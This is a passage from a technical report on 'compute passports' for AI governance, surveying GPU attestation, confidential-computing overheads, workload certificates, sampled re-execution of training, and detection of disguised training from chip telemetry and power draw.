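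Nesting one report inside the other links them more strongly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPUs' report into a free field of the CPU's report, so the CPU's signature covers both. The CPU signs whatever the software puts in that field, so the verifier must also check the CPU's measurement of the software to confirm that this version accepts reports only from GPUs attached to the same machine.

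*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the virtual machine's report to the server's TPM, so that a verifier can tell that both come from the same physical chassis. This is meant to stop an attacker from mixing genuine evidence from different machines. The scheme was designed to show a customer that a virtual machine runs in a trusted data centre, where nobody would tamper with the hardware. A compute passport cannot assume the hardware is safe from tampering, because the data centre's operator is the party under suspicion, but it could still use this link.

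The evidence must also come from the machine at the other end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) examines an attack on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in which a client checks a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation report that belong to different machines. The machine at the other end reads the client's data, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the correct answer, so the client notices nothing. Binding the attestation to the machine that receives the data prevents this, for example by including the connection's public key in the signed report. Without this binding, an operator could answer a regulator's checks from an attested server while sending a customer's data to a different one.

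### Caliptra, an open root of trust

When a root of trust has a closed design, outsiders must largely take it on faith. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly announced an open-source alternative, Caliptra, in 2022. Chip makers can build the free design into their own processors, and Microsoft's Russinovich presented it as a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Caliptra joined the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium, that December, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022).

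CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains how the block works. It starts at the same time as the chip's main root of trust, creates a cryptographic identity and receives measurements of the chip's other firmware. It can then sign those measurements for a verifier. The project has published the circuit design and firmware and put them through a security audit. Version 2.0 added signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so a regulator would have no say in the design. A published design also doesn't prove that a particular finished chip follows it, so someone would have to inspect the chip or trust the factory.

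Caliptra has been slow to reach products. In April 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* reported that the first chips with Caliptra would reach the market in 2026. The products publicly linked to it are mostly controllers that manage and protect servers. Axiado offers version 1.0 as an option in its control chips. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a developer's tutorial, describes ASPEED's AST2700 server-management chip as having a Caliptra root of trust, and the QEMU emulator project has code for starting that chip's software through Caliptra. Neither Axiado's chips nor the AST2700 are AI accelerators, and a founding company's support for Caliptra does not show that its accelerators contain it.

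This makes it hard to compare Nvidia's GPUs with AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs. CHIPS Alliance lists GPUs and TPUs among the chips Caliptra is meant for, which suggests that all three companies could eventually offer similar evidence. Google has a separate open root of trust, OpenTitan, but Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announces its use in Chromebooks, not TPUs.

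AMD and Google are also working on a way to rely less on the identity a manufacturer gives a chip. At an industry summit in October 2026, engineers from the two companies were due to present a method for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own certificates over SPDM. The device generates a new key pair and signs a request that ties the key pair to the device's existing identity and measured state. CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects Caliptra to adopt the method and SPDM 1.5 to include it. A regulator could in principle use the method to issue a certificate to each registered chip, but it would need to trust the manufacturer's certificate when enrolling the chip.

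### What confidential computing mode costs

A GPU in confidential computing mode encrypts its traffic with the CPU and blocks the server's operating system from most of the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this blocking by reading every address in the H100's control-register space, about 4.2 million fields. The share of fields that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 per cent with the mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, with it on. Nvidia has not publicly documented all of them.

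The researchers also found that the GPU's command channel encrypts commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. A hostile server could alter some of this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the researchers think might partly undermine the integrity of a job. This matters for a passport because the hostile server could belong to the operator. The researchers reported the problem to Nvidia.

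Operators will resist confidential computing if it slows their chips too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Each job ran both with and without confidential computing, using the same GPUs, disks and model files.

| Job | Cost of the mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
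| Running a model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% less output |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% less output |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% more time per step |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
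| Training the dense model on eight GPUs, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |

The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. The delay comes from communication, and on a single GPU most of it is avoidable. Each time the CPU submits a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. One popular program for running models made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, and

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

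which is close to the 2.28 milliseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured. Bundling the submissions together removes most of this cost. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while the CPU retrieves each new token, and their patches fix that.

With several GPUs, the mode also encrypts the traffic between them, which cuts the raw bandwidth of those links by 11 to 18 per cent. Software can't remove this reduction. It most affects training, where GPUs constantly exchange results, and jobs that read a prompt and write only a short answer. For the 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14 per cent with 256-token answers to about 1 per cent with 2,048-token answers.

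These are good measurements of one well-configured server. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai and assumed the mode was secure. They did not measure how long attestation takes, and apart from the main four- and eight-GPU results, many of their figures for running models come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. The small performance loss they found when running models fits earlier evidence. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of less than 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

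The benchmark also shows that confidential computing works across multiple GPUs, contrary to what Ansari wrote in the April 2026 taxonomy. Ansari's statement was true of Nvidia's first software releases for the H100. According to Gu and colleagues, a later release let one virtual machine use several H100s but left the traffic between them unencrypted. The B200 encrypts that traffic too, and Asad and Grunseid used eight B200s together for both training and running models.

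The limit is now communication between servers. Large clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential computing mode blocks this. Data for a GPU in another server has to go through both servers' CPUs and an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring network cards inside the protected area so that data would not have to take this route, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

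In the example cluster, Model A uses 3,072 chips, which would fill 384 eight-GPU servers. If the mode lengthened every training step by 13 per cent, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. The real delay could be much longer, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

### What a valid report shows

Intel's sample result shows what a relying party would actually receive for each GPU. It includes:

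- the chip's model and a unique identifier
- the driver and firmware versions
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether secure boot is on and debugging is off
- whether the certificates are valid and the nonce matches.

If all the checks pass, the relying party knows that a genuine chip had approved firmware and acceptable security settings when it signed the report. The result does not record the model on the GPU, the customer, the purpose of the job or the number of operations performed. It also does not give the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this gap and proposes recognising a GPU by small differences in its memory timing and checking its place on the network, a method that needs no key from the manufacturer.

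A report describes the chip only at the moment of signing, but confidential computing mode can provide some evidence about the period afterwards. The GPU must reset to change modes, and a secure reset deletes the encryption keys it shares with the virtual machine. If their encrypted session still works an hour later, the GPU has probably stayed in that mode. An outsider would learn this only if the software in the virtual machine kept a trustworthy record of the session.

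## Tying the report to the workload that ran

A regulator who knows that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware still needs evidence about the program, its data and its results to conclude that the chip helped train Model A. The first step is to hash the program as well. A confidential virtual machine already does part of this, since the CPU's report includes a hash of the software the machine started with. That hash is useful, but by itself it doesn't show what data the program used or what results it produced.

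### What a launch hash leaves open

Like any attestation, a launch hash is a snapshot, so it does not prove that the software is still running. Lucid gives users of its passports the same warning.

An attacker can also make an approved program misbehave without changing its file, so the file's hash still matches. When a program on a GPU calls a subroutine, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If the subroutine then writes more data to a buffer than the buffer can hold, the excess can overwrite that address and send the GPU to a different piece of code.

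Control-flow attestation is meant to catch this. Before the program runs, the verifier maps every permitted jump between pieces of its code. During the run, trusted software records the jumps that happen, and the verifier compares them with the map. Researchers had done this for CPUs for about a decade before *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) covered a CPU and GPU together. Most of the team work at Nvidia. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce far too many records. But the threads run in groups of 32 that normally move through the code in step, so WarpGuard keeps one record per group. It also records which line of the CPU program launched each GPU program, because an attacker could otherwise swap one approved GPU program for another and every hash would still match.

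WarpGuard detected an overflow attack of this kind in a test on a small Nvidia board made for robots and similar devices. Eight AI models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only function calls, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block of code. Much of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, and dedicated hardware could reduce it. Some CPUs have such hardware, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for GPUs.

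WarpGuard would be of limited use for a compute passport even if it were fast. It depends on the operating system and the GPU driver being trustworthy, but the operator controls both. It also can't handle GPU code that a framework such as PyTorch generates while the program runs. A training program can follow much the same path through its code whether it trains on novels or military documents, so even a perfect record of that path would not reveal the program's purpose.

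### Workload certificates

The fullest procedure for linking a chip to a job is in an appendix to the RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues. It assumes that the AI chips and CPUs have a form of secure boot that nobody can switch off unnoticed. This keeps system software that the verifier has approved in place beneath the operator's own programs. The certificate then comes about in four steps:

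1. The operator declares the job. When loading it, the operator states in a fixed format whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and any users' data. The code needs no separate declaration because the operator has to load it anyway.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data it handles during the run. In training, for example, the weights should be involved in the operations by which the chips pool their results, and should be the cluster's main output at the end.
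3. The system software tests whatever properties the rule requires, such as the model's score on a safety evaluation.
4. It signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 do not have to run on the cluster. The system software could sign a log of the job, and the verifier would test it later inside a trusted execution environment or on a small separate cluster that both sides have secured. The procedure also includes ways to detect missing certificates, which helps account for all the chips' time.

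Step 2 is the weak point. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research challenge because nobody has a reliable way to verify the code and the locations of the model and data "despite any potential obfuscation". A closely related task is working out from intercepted network traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared code, which they call an "unsolved problem".

Tying the report to the workload is difficult because the operator writes both the code and the labels. Watching what enters and leaves the cluster isn't enough, because the operator could hide a forbidden model's weights in harmless-looking output or generate the training data inside the cluster. The operator could also submit "training" code that only replaces the weights with finished ones hidden in the data.

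Baker and colleagues suggest making that last trick harder by restricting the form of the code. Nearly all AI training is some version of gradient descent, which repeats two calculations:

gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the model's weights at step i, Xᵢ is the batch of data for that step, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the batch. The gradient gᵢ describes how the loss would change with each weight. The update rule u computes the change in the weights from the gradients so far.

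The operator would submit these parts as separate functions. When re-running a piece of the job, the verifier would connect the functions itself and isolate each one from everything else. It could also limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of code, far too few to contain a large model's weights, and replace the operator's gradient calculation with one known to be correct. An operator who wanted to insert finished weights would then have to disguise them as the result of gradient descent. Inspectors could concentrate on the code that runs the model on the data and calculates the loss, where the operator would have the most freedom left. The operator might have to maintain two versions of the program, one divided up for inspection and one written for speed.

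An operator could also connect unapproved chips to the approved ones and use them to pass unlogged data. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that its neighbours run the required software, or the controlling CPU could list every chip's identity in the certificate.

### A working version on one GPU

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces something close to a workload certificate for a single machine. Their method, property attestation, proves a relationship between a job's inputs and outputs, such as "this model came from training that architecture on this dataset". The system largely avoids the problem of disguised code by running the job itself. The operator chooses from a list of operations, including preparing data, training, fine-tuning, testing a model and answering prompts, and software inside a confidential virtual machine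 performs the chosen operation.

A request specifies the operation and includes a nonce. The software loads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them, runs the operation on the CPU and an Nvidia H100, and hashes the outputs. For a training run, it hashes the model's architecture, the settings, the data, the trained model and the tokenizer, which splits text into units. It combines these hashes with the nonce and the name of the operation, and places the result in the free field of the CPU's attestation report, so the CPU's signature covers the job as well as the machine. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation report.

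Large datasets cause a problem because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the software has hashed it and before training uses it. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. The system uses a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the records' hashes together:

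H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Each record is hashed together with its position in the dataset, and the hashes are multiplied modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but changing a record or swapping two records in the dataset changes it.

The table shows how long several jobs took in a confidential virtual machine with and without property attestation. The fine-tuning, testing and data-preparation rows are for data on disk.

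| Job | Without | With | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters), data in memory | 401.6 min | 401.7 min | 0.01% |
| The same training run, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Preparing 1% of a collection of books for training | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
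| Llama 3.1 8B, 50-prompt chat session | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, proof for a single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

These percentages are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time, including attestation. By their measure, the single prompt has an overhead of 66 per cent, although it took three times as long with attestation.

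Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds in every job. That is a small share of the time in training, where each record needs a lot of computation, but a large share in data preparation. The single prompt is slow because the software must hash the whole 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds. The chat session needs only one such hash for all 50 prompts.

The team also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, and found that it met their goals. Their analysis assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. A regulator could not assume this about an operator that keeps the machines in its own building. The system also trains on only one GPU. On a cluster, each server could hash its share of the data, and multiplying those hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset, but the team left distributed training,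 including how to handle dishonest servers, to future work. An AI company would also have to get each new training method approved before using it, because the proof is only as reliable as the software that carries out the operation.

### Receipts that travel with the results

Model A needs 3,072 accelerators, which constantly exchange partial results. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor beside each AI chip would attach to every partial result a signed receipt describing which data went into it and how much computation it took. The next processor would add its own work and pass on a new receipt. Petrie and colleagues explain that a verifier could trace these receipts back to the model's random initial weights and add up the computation done since then.

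Adding up the totals from different chips can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip uses 5 units of computation to produce a result and sends copies to two others, which each add 3 units. If each passes on a total of 8 and a fourth chip combines their results, it will count 16 units, although the first three chips did only 11. The receipts therefore have to identify where each piece of work came from.

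Receipts could cover a model from training through deployment. Training receipts would contain hashes of the data, so the developer could later prove to an auditor which data it used. The guarantee processors would merge these into one receipt for the finished weights. When other chips used those weights to answer a customer, the receipt for the answer could contain the same weight hash, linking it to the training run. For Model A, the processors could add the 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier site to the 9.6 × 10²⁴ from the cluster, and issue a receipt showing only that the total exceeds 10²⁵.

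Merging works only for claims that a processor can calculate. A total is easy to compute, but "this model is safe" has no agreed technical definition, so a person might have to examine the detailed receipts. To show that a developer did *not* use a certain kind of data, Petrie and colleagues suggest proving that all the training data came from known, audited datasets. An operator might still smuggle in computation done elsewhere by disguising it as training data, which they consider an open but probably solvable problem. They describe these mechanisms as rough sketches, so there are no measurements of speed or cost to compare with PAL\*M's.

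### Re-running parts of the job

A verifier can also test a declared job by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the second copy.

Baker and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say such a test has to establish that a declaration is both *faithful* and *unique*. It is faithful if running the declared job produces the claimed results, and unique if, in practice, nobody could have produced a faithful declaration without running that job. The declaration for the fake training program that copies finished weights out of its data is faithful, because the verifier can re-run the program and get exactly the claimed results. It is not unique, because the operator may have produced the weights in a completely different way.

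Re-running tests faithfulness. To get uniqueness, the verifier has to impose further constraints, such as:

- requiring random starting weights and a random order of data, so that the operator cannot arrange either to reach a chosen result
- checking that each saved copy has memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models tend to
- looking for sudden jumps in the weights, which could mean that the operator has joined records of different training runs.

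Detecting sudden jumps requires a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment, because a random sample would probably miss the few places where two runs meet. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which set of constraints would rule out every fake, and that researchers have done only limited experiments. One of the strongest defences, the random data order, doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

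*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that makes re-running practical for models too large for a trusted execution environment. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The training runs on ordinary accelerators, without confidential computing. AFTUNE divides the training into a grid of blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider saves the values that pass between blocks, along with periodic copies of the weights, and sends the customer hashes of this data. Afterwards the customer chooses some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on a CPU re-runs them. It checks that the saved data match the hashes and that the recalculated values match the saved ones, apart from small rounding differences. Because one block's output is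 the next block's input, a provider can't falsify a block's output without creating a mismatch in that block or a later one.

The provider has to commit to the hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will check. If the customer checks a fraction p of the blocks and k of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Jin and colleagues give the example of 1,000 blocks, of which 100 are false. A customer who checks only 10 of the 1,000 has about a 65 per cent chance of catching the provider. If just one block is false, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the customer would have to check 650 blocks to raise it back to 65. Sampling is therefore good at exposing an invented training run but often misses a small, well-placed change, which matters less for a compute total.

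AFTUNE lengthened training by 11 to 28 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18 to 36 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one, depending on block size. Larger blocks add less overhead but take longer to check and accumulate more rounding error. Storage is the bigger burden. In the configuration with the least overhead, training the 14-billion-parameter model produced 179 gigabytes of records for 2,048 samples. At that rate, a million samples would need about 87 terabytes.

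Rounding also limits how well AFTUNE can check inference. Jin and colleagues found that the rounding errors with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, were large enough to hide a dishonest provider's changes. The errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers, but a service that normally uses 16-bit numbers would need twice the memory for its weights.

A regulator could not adopt AFTUNE unchanged for a compute passport. In AFTUNE, the customer supplies the data and settings, and the provider publishes the hash of the starting model in advance. An operator under investigation would choose the data, settings and starting model itself, which brings back the problem of uniqueness. The accelerators also do not sign the records, so the records can show that someone did the declared computation, but not that the chips named in the passport did it. To show that, the regulator would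 have to combine the re-run with attestation from the chips.

### What customers can get today

Lucid's "AI Passport" is an existing product that ties a signed report to running software, though for a narrower purpose. The passport lists the application's name, the type of trusted execution environment, a hash of the software package, a rating of how carefully the developer documented the build, the active safety monitors and an expiry date. It also contains the hardware's attestation and a signature from Lucid's verifier. The minimum build rating is zero by default, which imposes no requirements, so customers who care where the software came from should check the rating.

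The passport can include some evidence from after the launch. For each request and response, Lucid's software can sign a record of what the monitors found and what the policy allowed, and link it to earlier records so that altering any record breaks the links after it. This gives an auditor a history of the application's decisions. But the published format has no field for the amount of computation or for how the model was trained, both of which the EU threshold depends on.

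If the application uses a model from an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the passport changes from "verified" to "partially verified". The monitors and their signed records still work, but the passport lacks hardware attestation for the model because it runs on the other company's machines.

For *Beyond Training*, Ansari collected documentation in May 2026 from four large AI services: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None of them let customers obtain hardware attestation through the interface they use to send prompts. Google and Amazon both rent out machines with trusted execution environments, and Nvidia's GPUs support confidential computing, so Ansari attributed the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. He estimated that providers could close it in two to three years if a regulator required them to.

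Anthropic and Google sign records of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can later confirm the records are authentic. These signatures come from the company rather than the chip, and they don't bind the final answer to a particular set of weights, so a customer still has to trust the provider about which model produced an answer.

### A certificate for Model A

No existing system could issue a full certificate for 3,072 accelerators. If the open problems were solved, the certificate behind Model A's entry in the passport might look like this. In it, "measured" means the hardware or trusted software recorded the entry directly, "checked" means someone tested it against other evidence, and "declared" means it relies on the operator's statement.

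| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Start and end of the 90 days, with a fresh nonce for each | Measured |
| Chips | 3,072 identifiers, with firmware hashes | Measured |
| Software | Hashes of the system software and the training program | Measured at launch |
| Starting weights | Hash | Measured |
| Earlier training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from a certificate that ends with the same weight hash | Checked |
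| Data used | One multiset hash for all the records | Measured |
| Final weights | Hash | Measured |
| Type of job | Training by gradient descent | Declared, then checked against the code |
| Computation | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the program and the number of steps | Checked |
| Re-run sample | 460 random blocks, no mismatches | Checked |
| Nature of the data | Licensed books and public web pages | Declared |
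| Intended use | General-purpose assistant | Declared |

The system software signs the whole table, including the declared lines. Those lines could still be false, but the signature stops the operator from changing them later, which could help a regulator who finds out that the data came from somewhere else.

The sample of 460 blocks is large enough to catch substantial fraud. If 1 per cent of the blocks in the record were false, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1 per cent. A clean sample provides no evidence about other jobs that ran on the same chips.

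The line about earlier training determines whether Model A crosses the European threshold, so the operator has a reason to omit it and claim that training began from scratch. The verifier could not detect this from the hash of the starting weights, because a hash doesn't show whether the weights were random or partly trained. The verifier could require any new model to start from weights generated with a random number that the verifier supplies. Weights already trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not meet that requirement.

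The 1,024 rented chips are a harder case. Their certificate could include the same measured hashes, but the American exemption depends on the customer's claim that the program is a recommender system. An inspector could read the code to see whether it ranks products or posts for users. But some recommender systems are built on language models, and the same chips and much of the same code could run a chatbot. The inspector would therefore also have to look at what the program received and produced during the rental.

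## Checking workload claims against power and telemetry

The certificate for Model A depends on software that runs on the operator's own machines, and a tampered version could put valid signatures on false entries. A regulator therefore needs a second source of evidence, and can get some from the chips' activity. Their power draw, heat output, memory access and traffic with other chips all follow patterns that vary with the job. An operator can alter these patterns, but usually only by changing the job, which takes extra time or computation.

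### Chip counters and outside instruments

Nvidia's GPUs constantly measure their own activity. Ordinary software can read nine counters through Nvidia's management library, NVML: processor and memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going each way between the GPU and the rest of the server. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job.

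However, the software that reads the counters belongs to the operator, who could invent the numbers or replay readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitoring program, a hardware-backed signature on the readings, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant paths and attested monitoring firmware do not exist yet.

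The alternative is an instrument that the regulator owns, such as a probe clamped around a power cable. Its readings don't pass through the operator's chips or software, but someone has to stop the operator from tampering with it. The operator may also fear that the instrument could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, that the operator scan each device for added parts, and that physical limits restrict what the device can transmit.

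| Signal | Source of the reading | Whom the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory activity, temperature, clock speeds | The chip's own counters | The chip maker, and whoever controls the software that passes on the readings |
| Current drawn by one GPU | A probe on its power cable | The probe's maker and guards |
| Power drawn by the whole site | A meter on the electricity supply | The meter's maker and guards |
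| Data exchanged between servers | A tap on the network cables | The tap's maker and guards, and whoever supplies the decryption keys |

### Why training looks different

A model answers a prompt by running forward passes, which calculate an output from the input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The update step that follows mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU's power draw dips briefly. In a large cluster, the chips also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second.

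No single reading is enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the amount of calculation per byte moved from memory fell within the range for training. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

Ansari cites earlier classifiers, trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud dataset, that identified AI training across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. As of April 2026, he knew of no systematic test against deliberate evasion. Two studies published later that year ran such tests.

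### Classifying jobs from the chip's counters

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine counters could reveal hidden training. They used 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They did about 1,400 runs in total on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

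The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. They then classified each window with a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts the window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the trees' results are combined by vote. The researchers split the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. They kept all windows from the same run in the same group, so that recognising a run from training could not raise the score.

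The forest was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other workloads. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on a GPU model left out of its own training data.

To test disguised jobs, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier on them as they went. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs did badly against some families, catching 6 per cent of one and none of another, but once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case of that disguise.

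A regulator should expect disguises that it has no examples of, so the more useful test is the one in which Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data. The classifier then caught 95.2 per cent on average, or 92.2 per cent when the average includes two families designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked. It caught 87 per cent of one of those two and only 43 per cent of the other, which used fine-tuning that changes few of a model's weights. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of each of the four families that spread training over several GPUs.

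The averages overstate how well detection would work against a determined operator, who would pick the most effective disguise. The weakest result matters less for a rule about very large training runs, because slow, light fine-tuning is a poor way to add 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

Each run used at most one server with up to eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The disguises used the standard PyTorch framework, so an operator who wrote custom GPU code might disguise a workload better. The study also assumed nobody had tampered with the counters. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall, and for ordinary jobs the two rose and fell together. Some disguises also made the CPU work hard, which showed up in the plug's readings but not in the GPU's counters.

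### Measuring the current to one GPU

An external probe avoids the problem of forged counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the auxiliary power cable of a single H200. The probe tracks changes in the current by sensing the magnetic field around the cable. Each recording lasted five seconds, at 10 million readings per second.

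The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open-weight language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI recordings as training or inference. It used 30 features, most of which described how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies. The test split kept all recordings of a given language model together, so no language model appeared in both the training and test data.

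It classified 97 per cent of the recordings correctly, with a macro F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro score averages this over the three classes, giving each equal weight. That is a useful check here because a program that labelled every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

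Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They trained the forest on three kinds at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for every disguise except, again, light fine-tuning, where it caught between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that detects the power dip of the update step raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the method would handle a new one. In the four models for which the study gives figures, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

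All the recordings came from one GPU, and the inference jobs only read prompts, without generating any text. A later test suggests these limits matter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried two versions of the published classifier on new H200 recordings of a much smaller language model. The version trained on disguised jobs wrongly labelled every recording of prompt-reading as training. The version trained only on ordinary jobs rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this, but a regulator could not rely on such a classifier as published.

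### Looking for departures from the declared job

A compute passport already states what each chip should be doing, so the regulator could check only whether the chip's power signal matches the declared job. Kimpson tested this on an H200. The verifier first records the current while the chip runs each declared job, and a program learns what those recordings have in common. The program then flags any recording unlike them, without needing examples of training runs or disguised workloads.

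The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. When Kimpson ran it as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity. The GPU was idle for most of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. If the example cluster had one monitor per chip and the same rate held, the monitors would produce about 465 false alarms an hour.

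The method depends on good initial recordings. If they leave out a declared job, the monitor raises an alarm almost every time that job runs, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator trains a model during the recording session, the monitor may accept training as normal. Kimpson therefore recommends that someone witness the recordings and later test the monitor on known training runs. The recordings should also cover several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

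An alarm shows only that the chip ran an undeclared workload, which could be hidden training or a physics simulation that someone forgot to list.

### A meter for the whole site

Fitting a probe to every GPU would take a lot of work, so a regulator might prefer one meter on a building's electricity supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in power draw that training produces as thousands of chips calculate and then pause together. The frequency of this rhythm drifts as chips slow down or speed up, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track the drift.

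The method divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/36) × (sum of Lⱼ − sum of |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|)

Here kⱼ is the path's frequency step in frame j, and Lⱼ is how far that frequency stands out from the others, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalises jumps, so a strong, slowly changing rhythm scores higher than random noise.

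In simulations, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only two meter readings a second. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In a small training experiment, that disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

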